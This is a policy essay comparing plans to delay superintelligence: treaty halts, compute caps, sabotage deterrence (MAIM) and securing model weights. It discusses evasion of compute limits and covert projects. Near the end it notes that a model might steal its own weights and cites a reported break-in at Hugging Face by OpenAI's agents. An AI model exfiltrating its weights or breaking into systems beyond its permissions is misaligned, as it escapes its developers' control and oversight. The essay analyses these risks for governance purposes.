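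The off switch needs less agreement because a government can want the ability to stop AI without believing it should stop now. An official who worries about terrorists using AI, but not about human extinction, could support registering chips and monitoring large data centers. MIRI considers it "uncontroversial" that humanity should be able to halt a technology that might prove catastrophic.

That is probably too optimistic. A government that expects to win the race has a reason to oppose anything that makes a halt easier, and inspectors may learn secrets even if nobody uses the switch. The case for starting early is stronger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that monitoring features built into chips would take two to five years to become secure against a state that tries to defeat them, so governments that wait for an incident before starting may not have those features when they need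 them.

### What Aguirre would prohibit

Aguirre's plan does not limit every kind of progress. He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine three properties:

- **Autonomy.** The system can carry out long tasks or complex actions without much human oversight, as a self-driving car does.
- **Generality.** It can do many kinds of task, including some that its developers never trained it for. OpenAI's GPT-4 is an example.
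- **Intelligence.** It matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does this in one narrow field.

A system with all three could replace people entirely, and Aguirre calls it full artificial general intelligence (AGI). Developers would need government approval before training one. Before releasing it, they would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level and to include an off switch that nobody could remove. Aguirre hopes companies would not build such systems until they could meet these conditions.

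Some systems now in use may already have all three properties. Kirgis and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 agents that worked on research questions for six days with little oversight, and such agents can also do many other tasks. Aguirre rated OpenAI's o3 model as strong in intelligence in March 2025, and the newest models are more capable. Applying his rules now would probably mean withdrawing some products or making them less able to act alone.

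It may also be hard to keep a capable general model passive. Even if a model only answers questions, a user can connect it to a program that carries out its suggestions and asks it what to do next. Aguirre accepts this difficulty, so he would count a system as passive only if it could do little by itself even after modest changes. A highly capable open-weight model would probably fail this test.

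### Compute caps, liability and tool AI

As a backstop against superintelligence, Aguirre would cap the total compute behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP and a system's running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. The cap on total compute is more than any training run had used up to March 2025 and a thousand times MIRI's limit. Governments could lower it if methods improved or raise it if developers could prove their systems safe.

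Aguirre counts compute more broadly than the draft treaty does. If a developer uses a large model to train a small one, the small model's total includes the compute used to train the large one. This prevents the developer from dividing one illegal run among several smaller models. The speed cap also covers systems that become more capable by thinking longer after training.

Aguirre would enforce the caps with security features like those in phones. A chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop working when its licence runs out. It could also prove roughly where it is by answering a signal. If the answer comes back within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the sender, because no signal travels faster than light.

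Aguirre believes that current AI chips already have the hardware for a first version of his method. Scher and colleagues think owners could get around the chips' current features, so they want inspectors on site until better ones exist. Aguirre's method may be enough to control a company that wants to keep its chip supplier. A government that holds the chips and can take them apart is harder to control, so inspectors seem necessary in that case.

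Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable for harm, meaning they would have to pay even if victims could not prove negligence. Every company responsible for the system could be liable, and executives could face personal penalties, including criminal ones for the worst conduct. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive, small enough in compute, or reliably safe and controllable.

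Legislators could introduce such a liability law before regulators work out detailed standards. Its weakness is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion builds a system with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the expected payment is at most $10 billion. Aguirre accepts that liability cannot prevent harm on this scale and that regulators will have to. He would also let judges order companies to stop dangerous work.

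The plan would still allow a large AI industry. Companies could sell narrow systems with superhuman abilities, general systems that answer questions but do not act, and combinations of simpler tools whose work people can follow. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, so low caps need not prevent major scientific advances. Aguirre admits that cures for many diseases would take longer. He argues that people could still build more powerful AI later, once they knew how to do so safely, while a catastrophe would be permanent. But the deaths of people who would have been saved by earlier cures are permanent too, so his argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

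### Plan S and the use of extra decades

AI 2040 also offers a longer shutdown, Plan S, as an alternative to its main plan. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor who had spent months on the scenario was willing to go straight to a shutdown of more than 25 years. MIRI's halt could also last for decades.

People disagree about how to use so much time. Under a long shutdown, humans would have to do most of the alignment work themselves, so some participants wanted to make humans more intelligent first.

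One participant suggested that brain-computer interfaces might raise intelligence by three or four standard deviations, or 45 to 60 IQ points. One of the scenario's authors did not expect this, and said he would probably have written a different scenario if he did. Another participant thought reproductive genetics could very likely add two standard deviations, and perhaps three to six, within a single generation. A third now considered their earlier proposal for genetically enhancing adults far too optimistic, but still expected genetic changes to embryos to work within a couple of decades.

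These are guesses about techniques that do not exist. Even if clinics began in 2035, the first children would turn 25 in about 2060. Enhancement is therefore irrelevant to a ten-year pause and could help only late in a very long one. Many people would also object to it on moral grounds.

Alignment researchers could still use AI during a halt, since MIRI's treaty allows people to keep using existing models. Chen and colleagues tested agents on known alignment failures. The agents ran on a model from 2026, and each of their experiments used one chip for about 30 minutes. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is at most 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, thousands of times below the level at which the treaty requires approval. But the agents Kirgis and colleagues studied did badly on open-ended research, so humans would still have to decide what to study and interpret the results.

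Kokotajlo worries that during a long shutdown, negotiations over how to restart might go on for years and never reach agreement, while a covert project improves its methods. Those who prefer the shutdown worry more that officials will trust a misaligned human-level system during a pause like AI 2040's.

### Better methods weaken fixed limits

A limit in FLOP becomes less strict as researchers find more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *a* each year, the model fits under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after

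log(100) / log(*a*)

years. The table also shows when it would need less than 10²² FLOP, so that a developer could train it without approval.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until it fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until it fits under 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 1.5 times | 11 | 23 |
| 1.2 times | 25 | 51 |

The technical body could keep lowering the limits, and in an emergency its director could lower them immediately for thirty days. But the body would also have to lower the 16-chip limit. If methods kept improving by a factor of three a year, after two and a half years a single H100 would be as useful for training as 16 were at the start. Inspectors would then have to track individual chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues regard that as morally undesirable even if it were possible.

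Sudden improvements are harder to handle. The transformer design reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, as much as almost two years of ordinary progress. Another such advance could make the limits far too loose before the technical body noticed.

Developers might also combine small sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they worked together at full speed. Connections between distant sites would slow them down, but engineers are reducing the slowdown, so the treaty bans research on training across many sites.

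A compute limit is therefore useful mainly for gaining time. It might last for decades if research is also effectively banned, but only a few years otherwise. Aguirre's plan has no comparable ban. He admits that his caps might have to be lowered or could become irrelevant, and that governments would then have to regulate systems by their abilities and risks.

### Research bans and free speech

The research ban makes the compute limits last longer, but it restricts what people may publish and teach. Scher and colleagues dislike these restrictions but consider them necessary. They want the ban to be as narrow as possible, and suggest that governments could begin by restricting funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law.

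Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. It is still unclear whether the Constitution allows this. In 1979, the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

AI research would be harder to restrict than nuclear research. A physicist with a secret bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, while a programmer can test some ideas on a laptop. The boundary between restricted and permitted research is also less clear, because a better way to train a medical model might improve general models too. The technical body would draw that boundary, subject to vetoes by the American and Chinese governments. Either government could also use its new powers to silence critics.

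Scher and colleagues concede that some of their measures could help an authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison will persuade only those who expect someone to build a superintelligence soon. To everyone else, the ban is a real loss of freedom in exchange for protection from a threat they doubt.

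Secrecy could also delay the end of the halt. Experts have to agree that alignment methods work, which will be harder if some of the relevant research is illegal to publish.

### Covert projects when everyone else has stopped

AI 2040 protects against covert projects by raising its ceiling on AI capabilities. A halt keeps that ceiling fixed, so even a slow covert project would eventually overtake the public systems.

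Such a project would not need many chips. Running at half speed, the 42,000 H100-equivalents that would remain hidden in China under AI 2040's estimate could exceed MIRI's limit in about seven hours and reach Aguirre's cap in about nine months. Such a run would not necessarily produce superintelligence, but the chips would be enough to start serious experiments.

Scher and colleagues agree that the absolute number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the world's total, so they insist on tracing existing chips as well as new ones. They also rely on whistleblowers, because a large secret project needs many skilled staff, any of whom might report it to another country in return for asylum. This defence is reasonable against a project with thousands of employees but weak against a small group of loyal researchers.

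The treaty also leaves most chips in working order, so a country that openly broke it could start a large training run quickly. Scher and colleagues still prefer keeping the chips to destroying them, because they expect monitoring and the threat of force to be enough, and because people could keep using today's AI. If the monitoring failed, leaders might have to choose between letting a covert project win and ending the halt to race against it.

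### The lack of political support

Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction is far higher than the risk governments accept from nuclear power. But leaders would first have to believe the figure. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, only 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI at 10% or more.

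There is some public support for prohibiting superintelligence. In the 2026 conference version of the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues cite a late 2025 statement signed by tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures. It calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely. But signing such a statement is much easier than accepting foreign inspectors and a ban on some research.

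A partial agreement would gain less time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

Aguirre's first step requires the least agreement. The American government would ask companies to stop all training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not follow. He expects the political will to come from a wider understanding of the danger or from a serious accident. MIRI's off switch would be most useful after an accident, because governments that had already registered their chips could act within days. Under the draft treaty, governments that had not would have 120 days just to list their chips.

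## Superintelligence Strategy: delay through the threat of sabotage

MIRI's draft treaty keeps sabotage and military strikes as a last resort against countries that refuse to join. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose starting with the threat of sabotage, without waiting for a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang headed Scale AI, a data-labelling company, when they published the plan.

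*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state which sees a rival close to decisive superiority in AI will sabotage the rival's project, because it cannot rely on promises about how the rival would use its power. If every state expects this, each has a reason to hold back. The paper calls this arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. The plan would also keep dangerous models and chips from terrorists and strengthen each country's own AI industry.

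### From spying to missile strikes

The main target is fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors without human direction. A confrontation over such a project would escalate in steps:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on rival AI projects.
2. A state warns its rival which projects it would treat as a threat to its survival.
3. If the rival goes ahead, the state sabotages the project covertly, for example by corrupting a training run.
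4. If that fails, it launches open cyberattacks.
5. It then strikes data centers or their power supply with missiles or drones.
6. Finally, it threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The early steps give the rival a chance to back down. To keep a small attack from growing into a war, governments would discuss these steps and their warning lines in advance, build data centers in remote places, and accept inspections. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a worried rival would be left with only violent options.

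Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM both as a description of how states will behave and as a policy worth strengthening. Either way, it works only if rivals can see and disrupt each other's progress and have similar views on when a project has gone too far.

### Can rivals see the progress?

Radar and satellites can detect nuclear missiles in time for a response. Satellites can also find a large data center, but they cannot show what the model inside it can do. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that developers might put data centers underground or spread training over many sites. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) also argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the plan assumes.

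MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can also make a model considerably more capable after its main training run, in ways they do not fully foresee. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for the company's speed-up. A foreign intelligence agency would probably know less when it had to decide whether to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that security at most AI companies is so lax that a well-resourced state can learn what they are doing. They also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't make the threat of sabotage more effective.

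Inspections would help a state tell whether its rival has crossed the line, and the threat of sabotage is supposed to give it the leverage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, because to get inspections the state must threaten to punish a crossing it cannot detect without them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with espionage and add inspections later, which could work as long as the spies can gain access.

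This reliance on spies conflicts with the aim of keeping model weights secret. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security would have to be strong enough to keep out thieves who do not work for a government, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the project. A government with that much access might also copy the weights. One defender of the plan, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counted such theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But it also gives another government a dangerous model.

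### Can they stop it?

An attack on an AI project is less certain to succeed than nuclear retaliation, where a state can be confident that enough warheads will get through. But today's AI projects are vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja note that they depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Powerful states could also cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years.

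Critics expect sabotage to delay a project without ending it. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version of a damaged model. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy Iranian uranium enrichment equipment. The worm probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about AI, the American and Chinese sides often sabotage each other's projects, and both projects continue more slowly. If a project lost two weeks in every eight to attacks, for example, three years of work would take four.

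Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat would make a state stop. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they say that halting a program costs a state about as much as having a rival sabotage it, since it loses the program either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 and finishing the project costs 1. If sabotage has a chance *q* of stopping the project, the state gains by continuing as long as

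(1 − *q*) × 100 > 1.

The threat therefore deters it only if sabotage is at least 99% likely to work. If being stopped also meant a wider conflict that cost the state 100, the condition would become

(1 − *q*) × 100 − *q* × 100 > 1,

and a chance of about 50% would be enough. In this example, fear of a wider war does much of the deterring. MIRI expects that MAIM would have to rely on such threats, and considers them much more likely to get out of control.

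Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even if a determined rival keeps pursuing superintelligence. The rival would have to spend money and effort on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose less risky methods. If it also refused to negotiate, other states would know what it intended. These benefits are plausible, but they would only slow the race.

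Better protection could also make the confrontation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race but warns that if projects become resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that the United States apparently could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a nuclear warhead, so it might mistake a conventional strike on a data center for the start of a nuclear war.

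The attacker also has to fear retaliation for lesser attacks. In 2018 the American government declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who believed this might rather risk American superiority than attack first.

Spreading a project over many sites would make it even harder to stop. A reader of Delaney's review calculated that if training costs fall by a factor of three each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years. A state could then hide several copies of the project, and its rival would need to find them all.

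### Would they agree on when to act?

AI research becomes automated gradually, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A Chinese official following Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads would have found no obvious month to act. A developer could also advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja would set the threshold for sabotage at fully automated research. They say most projections put months to years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. MIRI replies that the transition might be much faster, and that a state that waited until then would be acting at the last possible moment.

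Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how severe the attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, and no company causes one through its normal business. AI companies, by contrast, automate more of their research because it makes them more competitive, so they will approach the line even if their governments never decide to cross it.

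Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state can use mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far, and that MAIM works even if the victim cannot identify the attacker. An unidentified attacker can still ruin a training run, but the sabotage is less effective as a warning. A company that cannot tell sabotage from a software fault does not learn that China objects to its research.

The two governments may also disagree about the stakes. Delaney reports that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might recognise the danger too late. A frightened government might instead attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja name Russia as a country with a weak AI program that might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

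They consider the nuclear comparison loose, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. They see a closer parallel in American action against Iran's nuclear program. This distinction answers some objections about retaliation, but a state that acts in advance relies on a forecast, which makes visibility into rival projects and clear lines more important. Unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

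Delaney puts numbers on his doubts. He gives a 70% chance that China comes to expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

The reader who calculated the fall in training costs put the chance at about 60% for milder forms of sabotage, but expected them to delay superintelligence by at most a few years. Both figures are personal judgements.

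### What would happen during the delay

Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a limited delay. They hope MAIM will hold off a dangerous bid for superintelligence "for some years", until states can set up a more stable arrangement with better verification. Companies could keep improving and selling AI in the meantime, as long as no rival government saw an attempt to dominate it.

The threat of sabotage depends mostly on how far one country is ahead of another. The commenter who defended the plan said that states would have less reason to attack if they were confident that none of them would fall far behind. The United States and China could then reach superintelligence at about the same time without sabotaging each other, unless one feared that the other would lose control of its system. Neither would have to produce a safety case or spend the extra years on alignment.

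Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that states will eventually develop superintelligence slowly, under international supervision, and share the benefits. They do not say who would supervise the work, what evidence of safety would be enough, or who would have to consent. MIRI's treaty at least lists conditions for ending its halt and gives the United States and China a vote. Under MAIM, each powerful state in effect has a veto because it can attack other states' projects. It could decide based on whether it was falling behind rather than whether a project was safe, and so block a safe project or tolerate an unsafe one.

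Several critics propose other ways to reduce the danger. MIRI would draw earlier lines that are easier to monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or concentrating compute in data centers. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasize resilience, so that the United States can deter conflict without disrupting its own technological progress. Their approach might reduce the temptation to attack, but it would not give alignment researchers more time.

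### Wang's essay against a handover to AI

Wang joined Meta in 2025 and now leads its superintelligence laboratory. On 22 November 2026 he published an essay on X, which TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes at length. He wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He found it hard to imagine humans controlling unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or a system a thousand times smarter than themselves. He criticised the "lazy" view within the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe.

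Wang based much of his case on a mathematician at Anthropic having used Claude to find a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Independent mathematicians thought the proof almost certainly valid, according to a *Scientific American* report cited in Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. Wang argued that AI research is far less demanding than finding such a proof, so models will probably automate it. But mathematicians can check a proof, while much AI research is open-ended, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly at open-ended research.

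The essay partly continues Wang's earlier position. In 2025, he and his co-authors treated fully automated AI research as a danger because one state might dominate the others and people might lose control of the result. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, their short version of the argument in TIME, predicted that the threat of sabotage would become "the default regime". In 2026, Wang appealed to the AI industry to change course. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", as ETV Bharat reported in *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

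Wang pointed to Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and to a proposal by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that all labs use the vast majority of their compute to serve customers rather than for self-improvement. A company with a million H100 chips that followed this advice could still have 100,000 left for AI research. Wang's appeal also relies on voluntary restraint, whereas Superintelligence Strategy (2025) assumed that states could not trust a rival to hold back unless they could stop it. Free Press Journal notes that Wang does not say whether Meta is on the "default path" he wants the industry to leave.

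Others reject a handover too. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi lists several AI researchers who want humans to stay in charge, but he thinks the companies have no workable plan for ensuring this. The only alternative he knows of that would be less bad is not to build superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang's essay by calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Wang still believes that people can build the technology and gain more control over their lives.

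## Limiting who can obtain model weights

A plan to delay superintelligence has to limit who can obtain the weights of the most capable models. A company that pauses gains little time if a rival can take its best model and continue developing it. Sabotage can interrupt a training run, but it does little against a model that someone has already copied.

### What a copy is worth

Anyone who copies a model's weights avoids paying for training, the most expensive part of building a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. With $78 million, a thief could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens.

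A thief who takes the weights also escapes the developer's control, since the developer can watch for misuse or close a customer's account only while the model runs on its own servers. Retraining the model to drop its safeguards may take little work. Chen and colleagues substantially changed a model's behavior with only about 2,400 training examples, though they were making it safer.

Nobody can take back a leaked copy of a model's weights. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

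Weights are still easier to guard than most of an AI company's other secrets. They fill terabytes of storage, so a thief needs time to move them, and few employees need to read them in full. By contrast, an engineer can memorize a model's design and leave with it.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from hacking and bribery to a military takeover of the building where the weights are stored. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), based on which attackers each level should withstand.

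| Level | Attackers it should withstand | What it asks of the developer, in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Good practice applied everywhere, with weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and the company's own staff | Few people with access, through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
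| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Critical protections built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights cut off from outside networks, except while serving users; eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and the cost rises steeply. From SL4 upwards, researchers lose much of their speed and convenience. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

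Over a long delay, attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state makes 20 attempts a year to get a model's weights and each has a 5% chance of success. The state would have a 64% chance of getting them within a year. To keep the total risk below 10%, defenders would have to hold each attempt's chance of success to about 1% over a six-month pause (10 attempts) or about 0.05% over a ten-year pause (200 attempts).

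### What is known about the laboratories

Lisa Thiergart noted in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, that laboratories do not publish the security level they have reached. She said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though she expected them to restrict the weights to data centers. A company that kept weights on laptops would not meet one of RAND's requirements for SL2. RAND offers its lists as guidance rather than a pass-or-fail standard, but this gap would be hard to excuse in a company that claimed to be protected against states.

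RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. One difficulty is that a model has to be connected to the outside world to serve customers. The first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026, and *Securing AI from exfiltration* says the SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes and trying to produce a standard companies can adopt. Because this work is unfinished, it is unlikely that any company has reached SL5.

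A company has good reason to hide the details of its defences, but an independent auditor could test them and publish only the level of security they provide. Without such audits, other governments cannot tell whether a laboratory's weights are secure enough for the delay they are asked to accept.

RAND's levels also describe human attackers, but a model might steal its own weights. A model that writes a laboratory's code and runs its experiments has much of an employee's access, and it may be a far better hacker than most employees, as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests. Measures designed for disgruntled staff may not be enough to protect a laboratory from an AI it defers to for its research.

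### Companies, states or an international body

In the simplest arrangement, each company stays in charge of its own weights and is asked to reach SL4 or SL5. This needs little international cooperation, but a company that complies pays for security that its rivals may not pay for. Everyone else must also trust the company's government and the company's leaders, who can use the model as they like. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services act against organisations on their own soil.

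*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes that states control weights much as they control sensitive information about weapons of mass destruction. Governments would help companies vet their staff, share intelligence about hackers and test the safeguards on models. Companies would check customers' identities before giving them access to dangerous abilities, so a virologist could get help that an anonymous user could not. Countries would agree never to release the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

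The aim is to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders from obtaining model weights. Hendrycks and colleagues consider security against a superpower implausible. They say that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and that many of their colleagues might fail a government background check. If the companies dismissed all these people, other countries would gain their talent. Hendrycks and colleagues also think public release may be far more dangerous than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than states to make biological weapons.

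Limiting who can obtain model weights is a sensible priority for preventing terrorism, but a weak basis for a long delay in developing superintelligence. A government that stole a human-level model could start its own automated research. The plan would then depend on the threat of sabotage to restrain that government.

Other proposals would give custody of model weights to an international body. Under *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a single, highly secure facility would have a monopoly on developing advanced AI, and member countries would share the benefits. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) builds on this idea. States would set up an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would gather most of the chips used for advanced AI in a few monitored facilities. It would develop models there and let members use them for approved purposes. A country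 that broke the rules would first lose access to the best models and could eventually lose computing capacity.

Under MSADS, the members could also act against the organisation. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off its chips remotely. The facilities would be far from cities, so a state could bomb them as a last resort without killing many people.

An international body would have fewer sites to guard and could monitor both how developers trained models and how people used them. But a single theft could expose the best model in the world, and the staff would come from countries with their own intelligence services. The remote switch would make it harder for the organisation to seize power, but once national economies relied on its models, a minority of members could use the switch for blackmail.

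| Custodian | Thieves that security must stop | Who must cooperate | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company | States, if the delay is to last for years | The company, with help from its government | The company's leaders and its government |
| States, through controls on weights | Terrorists, criminals and insiders | Governments with leading AI companies | Every government that holds or can steal a copy |
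| An international body | States, including those whose citizens work there | Nearly all states with many advanced chips | The body's staff and the members who can switch off its chips |

### Public research and closed weights

AI 2040 leaves the weights in data centers that companies own and the American and Chinese governments inspect. It would protect the weights even against states, while making nearly all AI research public. Its supplement *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes how to publish the research without exposing the weights.

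Research data centers would train new models, and other data centers would run approved models and send out only their answers. The research centers would store the weights and some of the training data in a database that no human could read directly. They would store code, prompts and the models' written reasoning in a second database, and anyone could request material from it. Everything that left a research center would go into a public record.

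The centers would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take

10¹² / 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 12 days, to get out at that speed. The limit would therefore not stop a thief who controlled the whole connection. But users would have to bid for shares of it, and everyone could see what they sent. A thief who managed to hide stolen weights in 1% of the traffic would need more than three years.

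AI 2040 places each country's new data centers next to its rival, which adds a risk. If the agreement collapsed, the owners would have to erase the weights as well as destroy the chips before the rival's army arrived.

The AI Futures Project accepts that much of the research would reach covert projects. It very roughly guesses that these projects would get about 67% of algorithmic progress. Its guess falls to 47% if auditors release only filtered reports, and to 14% if researchers have to stay inside sealed sites. These figures are higher than its estimates for all progress in capability because they cover algorithms alone.

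*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), supports the view that methods are hard to keep secret. It found 44 ways an attacker might obtain them. A thief may need only a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. To protect methods from the most capable states, companies might have to isolate their sites, vet staff intensively, and restrict travel and communication. The AI Futures Project would rather slow the discovery of new methods and let the public check safety cases.

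Publishing the methods reduces the benefit of closing the weights. Suppose a model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train and a covert project has 42,000 H100-equivalents running at half speed. With the published methods but no weights, the project needs about nine months. If methods improve threefold each year, the training time falls to three months after one year and one month after two. If they improve by only 1.2 times a year, the project still needs more than three and a half months after five years. Closed weights can therefore protect a long pause only if methods improve slowly.

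A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised the more immediate concern that someone might use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerous. They would not need a large data center if the technique required only a little further training. AI 2040 answers that governments should stop companies from developing such techniques, but governments would have to recognise the danger before the techniques were published.

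### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In *distillation*, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This gives the developer training examples that would otherwise be expensive to collect. The developer still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from, and the result is not an exact copy. RAND counts distillation among the ways to steal a model's capabilities.

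Generating a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would take about $10,000 worth of computing, at RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens. Companies charge more than this, but buying the answers could still cost very little compared with training.

Companies can limit how many questions each account may ask and look for suspicious patterns, but someone trying to copy a model may behave like a legitimate customer. RAND's experts agreed that nobody knew how well such defences would work.

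AI 2040 proposes that the public keep using the best models, so others could still distill them by training a new model on their answers. Its limits on chips provide a second defence, because training a large model this way would require a licensed data center. This defence is missing if companies guard their weights but governments do not control chips.

Governments can also limit who may use a model. In June 2026, the United States temporarily limited foreign access to Anthropic's models. A government can impose and lift such a limit because customers do not have the weights, but not on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. An access limit also makes distillation harder for foreign developers, although they may get access through a middleman and can still use any answers they have already collected.

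### How far open-weight models trail

Security measures cannot limit who obtains weights that a developer releases publicly. In *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months. Epoch AI estimated the lag at about four months in 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

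Each figure has limits. Test scores can understate the lag if developers train their models for well-known tests. The Institute's estimate covers only one kind of work, and open-weight models may be further behind in others. Comparisons of released models also leave out systems that companies use only internally. If progress speeds up, a four-month lag will represent a larger difference in ability.

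Suppose the leading companies stop at human-level AI in January and open-weight developers continue. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, anyone could first download a human-level model sometime between May and August. Even a lag twice as long would be short compared with the proposed delays. The AI Futures Project wants a ten-year delay, which is thirty times as long as a four-month lag. An agreement of that length must also bind the developers who are behind.

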